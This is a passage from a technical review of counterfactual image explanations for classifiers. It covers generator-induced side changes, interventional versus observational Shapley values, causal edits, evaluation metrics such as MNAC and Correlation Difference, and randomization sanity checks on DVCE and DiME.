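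The extra training would be enough to make features linked to race more pronounced after such a disease edit. A doctor who compared the X-rays before and after the edit could therefore conclude that a disease classifier uses race even if it doesn't.

The 2025 study found amplification in medical diffusion models too. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues edited breast density in mammograms. Some of the images contain circular skin markers, which have almost no correlation with density in the data (−0.04). At a guidance weight of 3, the AUC for the markers still rose from 92.9% to 98.2%, and in one example extra circles appeared. This is good evidence that a generator can produce side changes without having learned a correlation between the two features. In chest X-rays, editing sex at the same weight raised the AUC for sex by 7.5 points and the average AUC for the unedited attributes by 10.7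 points.

*Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) includes a change that does look like a learned correlation. The researchers edited chest X-rays by changing a diffusion model's text prompt. When they changed the patient's age, the pleural effusion also changed, although they had not specified any link between the two. The evidence consists of example images, so we can't tell how often this happens. The change is not necessarily a mistake, because the paper's comparison method assumes that age affects effusion.

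### Earlier evidence from GANs

Researchers had already encountered hidden side changes with GANs, which learn to generate images by training against a second network, the discriminator, that separates generated images from real ones. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) wanted to test gender classifiers on synthetic faces that differed only in chosen attributes. People rated 5,000 random faces from a GAN, and the researchers used the ratings to estimate a direction in the GAN's latent space for each attribute. Moving along the hair-length direction, for example, would make the hair longer or shorter.

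Editing a GAN's faces to have shorter hair also made them look more masculine. No classifier was involved, so the change came from the generator and the way the researchers steered it. The effect disappeared when they removed the edit direction's overlap with the directions for other attributes. This means the GAN could produce women with short hair, and the original direction had reflected the correlation between short hair and masculine appearance in the faces it generates.

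In case the adjustment had left some side changes, Balakrishnan and colleagues also asked people to rate the 8,000 test images, and used those ratings instead of the generator's settings as the truth. In one case people saw a man where the settings specified a woman. But the researchers later found that earrings, which nobody had rated, might have affected the classifiers. Counts of side changes have the same weakness, since they cover only the attributes someone thought to include.

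Two other GAN studies did involve a target classifier, and are harder to interpret. Both used AttGAN, which has separate settings for attributes such as hair colour and glasses. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* kept the young/old setting fixed and searched for edits that the classifier would label "old". The resulting edits added glasses to all three young women shown. The researchers checked CelebA, found that glasses are much more common among people labelled "old", and suggested that the classifier had learned this pattern.

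The classifier may use glasses to judge age, since the search followed its gradient and arrived at glasses. But AttGAN was also trained on CelebA. If its glasses setting also makes the skin around the eyes look slightly older, a classifier that judges age by skin alone would lead the search to the same setting.

Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, audited a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Starting from a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen, they searched for edits that changed the classifier's label, that AttGAN's discriminator rated as realistic, and that required only small changes to the generator's settings. Most of the edited faces they found had blonde hair, glasses, a smile or some combination of these.

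Del Ser and colleagues scored each aim separately, so their results hint at where the changes came from. Long blonde hair went with a strong response from the classifier, while glasses and smiles went with a high score for realism. This would suggest that the hair reflects the classifier and the other two reflect the generator, but it rests on a single photograph. They trace the pattern to the training data, in which most faces with all three features are female, but either model could have learned that correlation. They trained the classifier on photographs that AttGAN had not learned from, but these also came from CelebA, so they would have had much the same correlations.

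### The classifier may have learned the same correlation

The results without a target classifier show that generators can produce side changes by themselves, but not that the generator is responsible for the side changes in any particular explanation. The classifier has often learned from the same photographs as the generator. If old people in CelebA tend to have grey hair, a classifier trained on CelebA may well learn to use grey hair as a sign of age, and an edit that adds it may be a correct explanation. Balakrishnan and colleagues paid for about half a million human ratings, partly because a classifier's labels could have brought the same correlations into their method.

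The reply is good, but the added grey hair still isn't evidence that the classifier uses hair. The correlation in the data can lead the classifier to use grey hair and the generator to add it, so grey hair is likely to appear in the edit whether or not the classifier uses it.

The example from the previous section shows that a single edit is weak evidence of whether a classifier uses hair. When the classifier that uses only wrinkles guided the first generator, 60% of the edits had grey hair. If the classifier that uses both wrinkles and hair guided the same generator at a strength of 10, 95% would. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the classifier uses hair, and then sees grey hair in one edit, should raise that probability to only 61%.

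With the distance penalty from that example, the two rates become 17% and 73%, and the probability rises to 81%. This is more useful evidence, but it depends on knowing how often grey hair appears when the classifier ignores it (here 17%), and the edits of a single classifier don't show that.

A side change that goes against the correlation in the data is more informative. If edits towards "old" regularly turned grey hair brown, the generator's link between age and grey hair could not explain the change. The classifier would be the more likely source, although it might be responding to a third feature that is correlated with brown hair.

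## Should a good edit change correlated features at all?

If a classifier ignores hair, an age edit that turns the hair grey misleads anyone who thinks it shows what the classifier uses. Some researchers would still call it the better edit, depending on what they think an explanation should be true to. Those who want it to be true to the model would change only features the classifier uses. Those who want it to be true to the data would give an older face the usual signs of age, because a face without them is unrealistic and they think a classifier's behaviour on unrealistic images matters little. A third view is that edits should follow cause and effect, so an age edit could change hair colour, which age affects, but not gender.

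For the young woman with brown hair and the classifier that uses only wrinkles, an edit that is true to the model adds only wrinkles. An edit that is true to the data often turns her hair grey too, and if most old people in the photographs are men, it may also make her face more masculine. A causal edit may turn her hair grey but doesn't make her face more masculine.

### The same dispute over Shapley values

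Researchers who explain models of tabular data, such as loan applications, have had much the same argument about Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the credit for a model's output in one case. To compute it, researchers start with no features known, so the expected output is the model's average output. They then reveal the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders.

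The model needs a value for every feature, including those still hidden. The *interventional* version fills these in with values drawn from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. The *observational* version draws values only from cases that match the known features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version with a two-feature example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In a version of their example with faces, half the people have both wrinkles and grey hair and the other half have neither. The classifier outputs 1 for wrinkles and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. For a wrinkled face with grey hair, the observational version gives hair 0.25 credit, the average over the two orders in which the features can be added. If hair comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because everyone with grey hair has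 wrinkles. If it comes second, it adds nothing. The interventional version gives hair zero credit and wrinkles the full 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect one another in the people the data describe. So one can ask how the hair input affects the classifier's output without knowing why people go grey.

The two versions differ much as Haufe and colleagues' weights and patterns do. For a linear model, the interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so a feature with zero weight gets no credit. In the earlier Gaussian example, wrinkles and grey hair have a correlation of 0.6. For a face one unit above average in both, the observational version gives hair 0.3 of the credit and wrinkles 0.7, although the classifier ignores hair.

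Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the use. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four features, including age and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but body mass index still received credit under the observational version because it correlates with the other features. They point out that this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through features correlated with it.

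Their example of being true to the model is a bank that turns down loan applicants. They trained a linear model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional ranking picks out the features whose change moves the output most. But that output also decides whether the applicant gets the loan.

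"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. The first linear model tested tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can drop a gene that matters. For this model, observational Shapley values divided the credit among correlated genes and recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did. A different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values and took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

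Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

### The case for staying realistic

A weakness of interventional values is that computing them requires running the model on combinations of features that don't occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla et al., 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit. Keeping some of its pixels and taking the rest from other digits produces a jumble that nobody would write. The model wasn't trained on such images, so its output on them may have little to do with its output on real digits.

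They also tested how often this leads to wrong explanations. In an artificial dataset with 20 features, the outliers broke the usual pattern in the first five, so a correct explanation should have given those five the most credit. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The observational ones were wrong far less often.

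In another experiment, on hidden bias, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, while the observational values were similar for both networks. A network can achieve this by inferring a person's sex from other columns, so that it no longer uses the sex column but still treats almost everyone as it did before.

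Observational values depend only on a model's behaviour on realistic data, so two models that agree there get the same explanation. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage. But they show that as a model approaches the best possible predictions, its observational values approach a measure of how well each feature predicts the label. An explanation of an excellent age classifier would then describe ageing in the photographs, and one could produce it without running the classifier.

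### What carries over to images

A guided diffusion edit resembles the observational version, because the generator changes the rest of the face to match the new wrinkles. Changing only the hair and running the classifier again resembles the interventional version. A stronger distance penalty reduces these other changes, which moves an edit towards the interventional version.

Being true to the model is in one respect harder with images than with tables, where each feature has its own column and can be changed directly. A photograph has only pixels, so changing the hair and nothing else requires an editing tool, which may have learned correlations of its own.

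The objection about unrealistic inputs, however, is weaker for images. A wrinkled face with brown hair is realistic, since 40% of old people in the earlier example don't have grey hair. The objection applies better to a beard that looks pasted onto a woman's face, because the classifier may be responding to the pasting.

It also matters whether a combination is impossible or just rare. Some women have beards, and some people go grey at twenty. Oueslati and colleagues count it as a strength that their method does not add beards to women. But a classifier that uses hair as a shortcut for age will make its mistakes on people like those who go grey early, so its behaviour on unusual faces can matter a great deal.

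Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They call a counterfactual *plausible* if it follows the true distribution of the target class, and *faithful* if it follows the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. The definition in *CounterFlow* (2026) is closer to plausibility, because it requires an edit's probability density among real images of the target class to exceed a threshold.

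Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier labelled all three results "7" with high confidence. One edit was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, made with a generator, looked like a proper 7. We can't use the flip rate to judge which edit best describes the classifier. The third is the easiest to understand, but some of its shape may come from the generator.

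Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, make the same complaint about edits from diffusion models. They instead search for the edit among the classifier's internal features, but they must still train a network to turn those features into realistic images.

People may also not want counterfactuals that are fully faithful in Altmeyer and colleagues' sense. Most classifiers learn to tell classes apart without learning what a face looks like, so an image can be typical of "old" for a classifier without being a face. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) addresses this by training the classifier until its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

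Bender and colleagues require that the change from the original to the edit be plausible and that the classifier respond strongly to it. These conditions rule out noise patterns and weak quirks of the classifier, but they apply to the edit as a whole, so an edit that adds wrinkles and grey hair can meet both even if the classifier responds only to the wrinkles.

### Edits that follow causes

*Counterfactual Image Editing*, by Pan and Bareinboim, sets out the causal position in detail. Its main example is the ageing edit that also turns a woman into a man. Age affects hair colour. Age and gender don't affect each other, but they are correlated in the CelebA-HQ faces that the paper uses, where 71% of the young people are female and 66% of the old people are male. An edit that changed only age would keep her a woman but would not turn her hair grey. Pan and Bareinboim consider both edits wrong,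 because the question is how this woman would look if she were older.

They prove two results about how far data can answer that question. The first is that labelled images alone almost never determine the counterfactual image. Suppose again that 10% of young people and 60% of old people have grey hair. Age may cause the greying, or some hidden factor may have made the old people in the collection more likely to be grey, with age having no effect on hair. The photographs and labels could be identical in both cases, but making the woman older could turn her hair grey only in the first. A generator that reproduces the photographs perfectly could therefore still produce the wrong counterfactual.

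The other result is that a correct causal graph, which records what affects what, isn't enough either. One reason is that photographs contain features nobody has labelled. In Pan and Bareinboim's example, half the people of every age smile. Age may have no effect on smiling, or ageing may make every smiling person serious and every serious person smile. Both possibilities fit the same graph and the same images.

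The graph also doesn't determine what would happen to a particular person, even for a labelled feature. Suppose age affects hair colour and nothing else links the two. Of 100 people, 90 would have brown hair when young and 60 would have grey hair when old. If the 10 who are grey when young would also be grey when old, then 50 of the 90 brown-haired people would go grey. If those 10 would all have brown hair when old, then 60 of the 90 would go grey. The chance that a brown-haired young person would be grey when old is therefore between 56% and 67%. The data can't narrow this range, but if we also assume that grey hair never turns brown again, the chance is 56%.

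A known causal graph still provides some guarantees. An age edit must leave gender unchanged, because age doesn't affect it, and must keep the chance of grey hair within its bounds. Pan and Bareinboim built a generator that respects these limits for the labelled features a user cares about. They tested it on images of coloured digits, where higher digits were less likely to have a bar across the top. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should leave it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. Their generator stayed within the bounds, while a standard one often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar. For faces, the evidence is a set of example images, in which their method kept the person's gender and the other methods sometimes changed it.

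*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) applies causal editing to diffusion models by pairing them with a causal model. It describes a trade-off between following the causal relationships and keeping the person recognizable.

Causal edits don't require a target classifier, which limits what they can explain about one. If an age classifier uses only wrinkles, a perfect causal edit will still turn brown hair grey more than half the time. If the classifier treats masculine features as a sign of age, which it could well learn from CelebA-HQ, the edit will hide this by keeping gender fixed. Janzing and colleagues stress that causes in the world are separate from causes of the classifier's output.

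*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) brings a causal approach to the debate on Shapley values. It fills in the hidden features with values they would take if someone set the known ones. When two features correlate only because of a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result equals the interventional value. When one feature affects another, it also gets credit for its indirect effect on the model's output through that other feature. The Shapley values therefore depend on the world's causal structure as well as on the model.

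### How the metrics take sides

Researchers who compare editing methods also have to decide whether side changes count for or against a method. The *mean number of attributes changed* (MNAC) counts them against it. It is the average number of attributes for which an oracle's yes/no answer differs between the original and a successful edit. DiME's 3.72 for smile edits compares with 4.63 for DiVE, an older method that edits a compressed code of the image. (This was after Jeanneret and colleagues had run DiVE for more steps, because its flip rate was only 44.6% otherwise.)

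Jeanneret and colleagues think, with good reason, that a low MNAC gives a false sense of quality. Suppose a smile classifier has learned to use several features that correlate with smiling. One method changes all of them, and another changes only the mouth. The first reveals more about the classifier but gets a worse score, because MNAC counts every changed attribute, including those the classifier uses.

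Edits can stay small without hiding this reliance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each edit ideally change a single concept and that a set of different edits together reveal everything the classifier uses. Each of these edits could have a low MNAC. But if each method contributes only one edit per image, as is usual when MNAC is reported, the objection still applies.

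Jeanneret and colleagues proposed *Correlation Difference* (CD) instead. Let q be the attribute that the edit targets and a any attribute. For each successful edit, let δ_a be +1 if the oracle finds that the edit added a, −1 if it removed a, and 0 if a stayed the same. Let c_qa^M be the correlation between δ_q and δ_a across all the edits made by method M, and c_qa the correlation between the two labels in the dataset. Then

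CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c_qa^M|

DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, where lower is supposed to be better. The researchers took this narrow gap as a sign that DiME's clear lead in MNAC was misleading.

The problem is that c_qa comes from the dataset's labels and doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose an attribute has a correlation of 0.4 with the label, the classifier ignores it, and half the edits add the target attribute and half remove it. A faithful method leaves the ignored attribute alone, so δ_a is always 0 apart from a few random oracle errors. c_qa^M is then about zero, and the attribute adds 0.4 to CD.

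Now suppose that the generator changes the attribute in 16% of the edits, always in the direction that the correlation predicts. The covariance of δ_q and δ_a is 0.16, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.4, so c_qa^M is 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 and the attribute adds nothing to CD. CD therefore gives a perfect score to a method that changes a feature the classifier ignores, and it penalizes the faithful method.

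CD can also penalize an edit for revealing that the classifier really relies on an attribute, even though CD was meant to correct this problem. If the classifier relies on the attribute so heavily that every edit has to change it, c_qa^M is 1 and the attribute adds 0.6 to CD. With a method that never revealed the reliance, the attribute would add only 0.4.

CD measures whether edits match the dataset's correlations. This would be a reasonable measure if we already knew that the classifier had learned those correlations and used them to the same degree. A classifier trained on CelebA may come close to this, but the edits are supposed to reveal whether it does.

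Later papers don't all compute correlation difference the same way. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* measures how editing changes the correlations among the oracle's predicted probabilities. If the edits reverse every face's target label and leave the ignored attribute alone, the correlation between the two goes from 0.4 to about −0.4, which adds about 0.8 to the score. This version penalizes faithful edits even more, and its scores can't be compared with DiME's 2.30.

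### Which position suits which use

Someone auditing an age classifier to find out whether it uses hair needs an explanation that is true to the model. If an edit turns hair grey and the classifier ignores the change, the auditor may wrongly conclude that it uses hair colour. A causal edit could hide a reliance on gender. An audit for discrimination also has to check whether the classifier's predictions differ between groups on realistic data, which can happen even if it doesn't use the group feature. The income network, for example, made nearly the same predictions after it stopped using the sex column.

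Advice for a person must be more than true to the model. Suppose an automated check rejects someone's passport photo. The advice has to change the checker's answer, so it must be true to the model. It must also be possible to follow, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) expresses as changing only features that the user can feasibly modify. *P²CE* (2026) adds that the result should be probable in the data. The advice should also account for causes. Taking off glasses removes their reflections, so a useful edit would remove both. An edit that also made the person look younger, because young people in the training photographs wear glasses less often, would not help. Chen and colleagues' loan test does not consider whether applicants can make the changes, since its features include age, which applicants cannot set to the average.

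If the goal is to describe the world, the classifier is at most a tool. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response doesn't care which of two correlated genes a particular model happened to keep. An edit meant to show what old people in a photograph collection tend to look like should match the data, including all its correlations. But to show how one particular woman would look at seventy, the edit has to be causal, which requires assumptions about ageing that can't come from the photographs.

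## What happens when the classifier is random or absent?

To find out which changes in an edit come from the classifier, an auditor can randomize the classifier's weights, or remove it entirely, and repeat the edit. Any change that still appears did not depend on what the classifier had learned. Researchers first used this idea on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's answer.

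### Randomization tests for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the saliency maps of trained networks with those of the same networks after replacing their weights with random numbers. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that hardly changes can't describe what the network has learned. In one version of the test, they randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and in another, one layer at a time.

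The plain gradient passed the test, but some widely used methods failed. Guided backpropagation, which follows the classifier's gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced nearly the same picture of a bird whatever the weights were. The picture resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Viewers could easily find it convincing, because they expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

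Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training labels (theirs reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images), but it can only guess on new images. If a method draws the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't explain how an image relates to its correct label or, in their example, how a CT scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

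A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows how a bad method can pass. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to zero when the maps are unrelated, so a method that draws fresh noise every time gets an excellent score.

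Binder and colleagues also found that randomizing some of the layers changes a network less than one might expect. If the untouched early layers don't respond to a patch of lawn, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lawn blank before and after the later layers are randomized. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. In one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which fails the test, was also better than the plain gradient at finding regions that lowered the classifier's score when blurred. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can pass or fail a method but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

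The result of a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that combine two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, doing as well as the plain gradient.

### What has to change when the explanation is an image

An edited photograph is mostly the original photograph, so two edits of the same woman will look alike whichever classifiers guided them. Adebayo and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in methods that multiply the gradient by the input image. A bird in the input stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, because the image dominated the product. A test of edits therefore has to compare the changes, for example by subtracting the original or by counting how often the hair turns grey.

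A diffusion model adds fresh noise as it works, so two edits can differ even when the classifier is the same. Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME five times on each face and found an average distance of 0.213 between runs, measured with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares images using a pretrained network's internal activations. A randomization test therefore has to use the same noise for the trained and the random classifier, or show that their edits differ by more than repeated edits with one classifier do. Otherwise the generator's randomness would let almost any method pass, as noise does for saliency maps.

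These tests also need to account for the strength of the guidance. DiME retries each failed edit with a higher guidance weight, so a random classifier whose prediction never changes would always end up with the highest weight. The opposite happened in *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which edits images without a generator by raising a chosen classifier output while penalizing changes to the classifier's internal activations. The researchers edited a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four bird classes while randomizing more and more of the classifier's layers. At first the edits moved towards seemingly random targets. Later they stopped changing the image because the penalty outweighed the remaining guidance from the classifier. An unchanged image in such a test may therefore reflect the penalty more than the method.

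One way to avoid the first problem is to turn the edits into heat maps. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) did this for chest X-rays edited with an autoencoder. As the researchers randomized the classifier, one version of their maps became uncorrelated with the original map faster than the maps from competing methods did. That is a good sign, but if Binder and colleagues are right, a faster drop is no reason to prefer one method over another when both pass the test.

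Tests like these are rare for edited images, although edits need them more than heat maps do. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no standard procedure, with many studies relying on a few examples judged by eye. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) notes that an edit may reflect the classifier, the generator's prior or an accident of the optimization. Its method avoids the influence of a generator's prior by not using a generator. Instead, it shifts pixel values in part of a healthy scan towards those of a diseased one until the classifier's answer changes.

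### A random network guiding DVCE

The fullest test with a diffusion model comes from Väth (spelled Vaeth in the later paper with the glasses edits), Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They ran DVCE with six trained ImageNet classifiers and with an AlexNet (an early image-recognition network) with random weights. They edited 300 photographs, 50 from each of six classes. The main results concern edits to a closely related class, such as cheetah to leopard or mashed potato to carbonara. Five of the trained classifiers also served as oracles for edits guided by the other networks.

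Väth and colleagues expected the random network to produce no meaningful changes. As they had predicted, it assigned none of its own edits to the target class, but the oracles assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class. An edit towards "leopard" could apparently produce something that other networks recognized as a leopard, even though the network guiding it couldn't distinguish leopards from other classes. The edits were also about as realistic as those guided by the trained AlexNet, with a realism score of 1.18 against 1.16, where lower is better.

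The flip rate of zero provides limited reassurance, because a network that guesses among 1,000 classes would assign an average of only 0.3 out of 300 edits to the target class. The random AlexNet also assigned none of the other classifiers' edits to their target classes, including those that the oracles did assign to them, so it probably would not have classified even a perfect image of a leopard correctly.

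### Where the leopards came from

The push towards a leopard came from the robust second classifier that DVCE uses to clean up the gradients of ordinary classifiers, not from DVCE's generator, which is unconditional. When Augustin and colleagues guided DVCE with an ordinary classifier alone, it made hardly any visible changes, much like an adversarial attack.

At each step, DVCE computes the target classifier's gradient v and the helper's gradient w. It imagines a cone around v that contains every direction within 30 degrees of it. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE follows w. If w lies outside, DVCE projects it onto the cone's surface and rescales the result, which gives a step of length 1 in the direction

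cos 30° · v/|v| + sin 30° · w⊥/|w⊥| ≈ 0.87 · v/|v| + 0.5 · w⊥/|w⊥|

Here w⊥ is the part of the helper's gradient perpendicular to v. The step still raises the target classifier's output, at least locally, because most of the step is along v.

With a random network, v is unrelated to leopards. Two unrelated directions among the nearly 200,000 pixel values of an ImageNet picture are usually close to perpendicular, so w probably lies well outside the cone and w⊥ is almost all of w. Each step then moves the image 0.87 units in a meaningless direction and 0.5 units towards what the helper classifies as a leopard. The meaningless part has little effect on the animal, while the helper's part pushes the same way step after step.

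Väth and colleagues confirmed this by removing the helper. The table shows the share of edits each oracle assigned to the target class, for the random AlexNet and for ConvNeXt, one of the most accurate classifiers they tested.

| Oracle | Random AlexNet, with helper | Random AlexNet, without | ConvNeXt, with helper | ConvNeXt, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier (the helper) | 21% | 1% | 28% | 1% |
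| Trained AlexNet | 23% | 4% | 36% | 6% |
| UNet | 22% | 1% | 40% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt | 17% | 1% | – | – |
| Swin | 14% | 0% | 54% | 20% |

Without the helper, the oracles found the target class in only 0% to 4% of the random network's edits. Some of these detections may be ordinary mistakes, since a network can also mistake an unedited cheetah for a leopard. The helper was one of the oracles, so its figure of 21% is not independent evidence, but the other four oracles' results agree with it.

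A second experiment supports the same conclusion. DVCE normally gives the classifiers a denoised estimate of the image. Without that estimate, ConvNeXt's flip rate fell from 95% to 37%, while the oracles' figures for the random network changed by at most 3 percentage points. The helper was trained on noisy images, so it did not need the denoising.

So the target class in the edits came from a second classifier, not from the diffusion prior, which would only have helped make the leopards realistic.

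The ConvNeXt columns matter more to DVCE users. Without the helper, ConvNeXt still assigned 83% of its edits to the target class, but the trained AlexNet agreed in only 6% of cases. Väth and colleagues conclude that the helper makes the difference between real counterfactuals and adversarial examples. That seems right as a description of the images, but it complicates using the edits to explain ConvNeXt, because much of what made them recognizable to other networks depended on the helper, which is a different classifier.

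### How much of the change needs a trained classifier?

Väth and colleagues also measured the LPIPS distance between each edit and its original. Without the helper, it was about 0.22 for the random network and 0.25 for both ConvNeXt and Swin, so the random network's edits changed the photographs almost as much as those of two of the best classifiers. The generator has to redraw the detail lost to the noise whichever classifier guides it, so much of the visible change may occur even without a trained classifier.

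LPIPS distances aren't additive, so these figures don't show that the generator caused 0.22 of the 0.25, or 88% of the change. Two edits can be equally far from the original and have nothing in common, for example if one has redrawn the grass and the other the fur. A trained classifier can also cancel some of the generator's drift by preserving a detail that would otherwise have changed. The distance between the edits made with and without the trained classifier, using the same noise, would be a better measure of what that classifier adds.

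The random network influenced the edits because DVCE rescales the gradient to a fixed length, which makes guidance from random weights as strong as guidance from trained ones. Some of the 0.22 may come from that guidance, so measuring drift alone requires an unguided control.

### DiME without guidance

Jeanneret and colleagues removed the classifier's guidance in an ablation of DiME on a small set of validation images. The classifier's prediction changed in 8.6% of cases, compared with 97.9% for the full method. This is strong evidence that the generator's drift seldom changes the prediction and that DiME's success depends on guidance. It doesn't show which parts of a guided edit changed the prediction.

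More surprisingly, the average change per pixel value was larger without classifier guidance (0.049) than with it (0.043). This is hard to interpret because the averages cover only successful edits, which include nearly all the guided edits but fewer than one in ten of the unguided ones. Those few may be unusual, either because the generator happened to change them a lot or because the original faces were already close to the classifier's decision boundary.

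DiME's guidance also includes two terms that keep the edit close to the original photograph, and the unguided run lacked them. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that one of these, the perceptual term, may explain why the guided images scored slightly better for realism. A cleaner control would set the weight on the classification term to zero and keep everything else, as Vaeth and colleagues in effect did in their glasses experiment.

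An unguided control still helps catch changes that the generator makes to every picture. In DiME's edits, pendants and hands often change shape slightly because the generator can't reproduce them exactly. A viewer who sees a changed pendant in a smile edit might wonder whether the classifier associates jewellery with smiling. If the pendant changes in the same way without guidance, the change isn't evidence of that association.

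### Rejecting edits that fail

Väth and colleagues recommend preventing results like the random network's leopards by discarding every edit that the target classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would have removed all of the random network's edits. The check takes almost no extra work, and an edit that doesn't change the classifier's answer isn't a counterfactual anyway.

The rule is weaker when there are only two classes. In DiME's unguided run, 8.6% of the edits would have passed, although they were made without the classifier. The classifier's average confidence in the new answer was 74% for these edits and 92% for DiME's successful ones, so a stricter threshold would reject some of them. A random two-class network could pass many more, because if its output stays close to 50% for every face, a tiny change may flip its answer.

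Rejection also doesn't remove the helper's contribution to the edits that pass. Outside the cone, the helper contributes changes along w⊥, which is perpendicular to the target classifier's gradient, so a small step along it leaves the target classifier's output almost unchanged. Suppose the helper associates zebras with grassland and the target classifier uses only the stripes. The finished edit may show a striped animal on newly added grass. It passes because of the stripes, and the viewer can't tell that the grass came from the helper.

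Some of the helper's changes must still have mattered to the target classifiers, because the helper raised the flip rate from 83% to 95% for ConvNeXt and from 71% to 90% for Swin. What holds for one small step may not hold for the whole edit. The rejection rule can't separate these changes from the rest because it tests only the finished image.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter check, measuring what share of the edits that flip the target classifier also flip a retrained surrogate. This is a sensible way to find edits that exploit a quirk of one set of weights, but it still misses side changes that the classifier doesn't use. If an age edit adds wrinkles and grey hair, and both classifiers use only wrinkles, the edit will flip both.

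### Why passing is weak evidence

An editing method with an unconditional generator and no helper passes the test if its edits change completely when the classifier's weights are random. In the example of the young woman with brown hair, a random classifier adds no wrinkles, so her hair turns grey only 10% of the time, against 60% with the classifier that uses only wrinkles. The grey hair therefore depends on the classifier's weights, even though the classifier ignores hair. Subtracting an unguided edit fails for the same reason.

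The generator's correlations affect an edit only when something moves a feature that has correlates, and a random gradient barely moves any such feature. A face of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values. If wrinkles correspond to one direction among them, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.0045 along it. With the correlation of 0.6 from the Gaussian example and no distance penalty, the wrinkles then add about 0.003 units of grey hair, compared with 0.6 if the same push were aimed directly at wrinkles. A stronger random push mostly adds noise, which the generator removes or turns into artefacts.

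The gradient of a real random network has some structure. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single layer with a random filter can produce saliency maps that trace edges. But tracing edges is not the same as detecting age, and there is no reason to expect a random network to push a face towards wrinkles more than towards anything else.

Randomizing the classifier is best at detecting a second source of information about the target class, such as DVCE's helper, a class-conditional generator, or a text prompt that contains the word "old". Either of the last two could age a face whatever the classifier's weights were. When only the target classifier has learned anything about the target class, the method is almost certain to pass the test, but the generator can still add grey hair to every wrinkled face.

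A network trained on shuffled age labels would be a somewhat harder test. Because it was trained on real faces, its gradient may change real features along with their correlates. But its "old" label is arbitrary, so the edits would seldom involve the link between wrinkles and grey hair. Measuring how much grey hair the generator adds by itself requires a control classifier that responds strongly to wrinkles and is known to ignore hair.

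## What do classifiers trained in different ways reveal?

Researchers can get such a control by training one classifier that relies on a feature and one that doesn't, then editing the same photographs with each while keeping the generator, the random noise and the settings fixed. Only the classifier's factor in the three-factor formula changes, so any difference between the two sets of edits comes from the classifiers.

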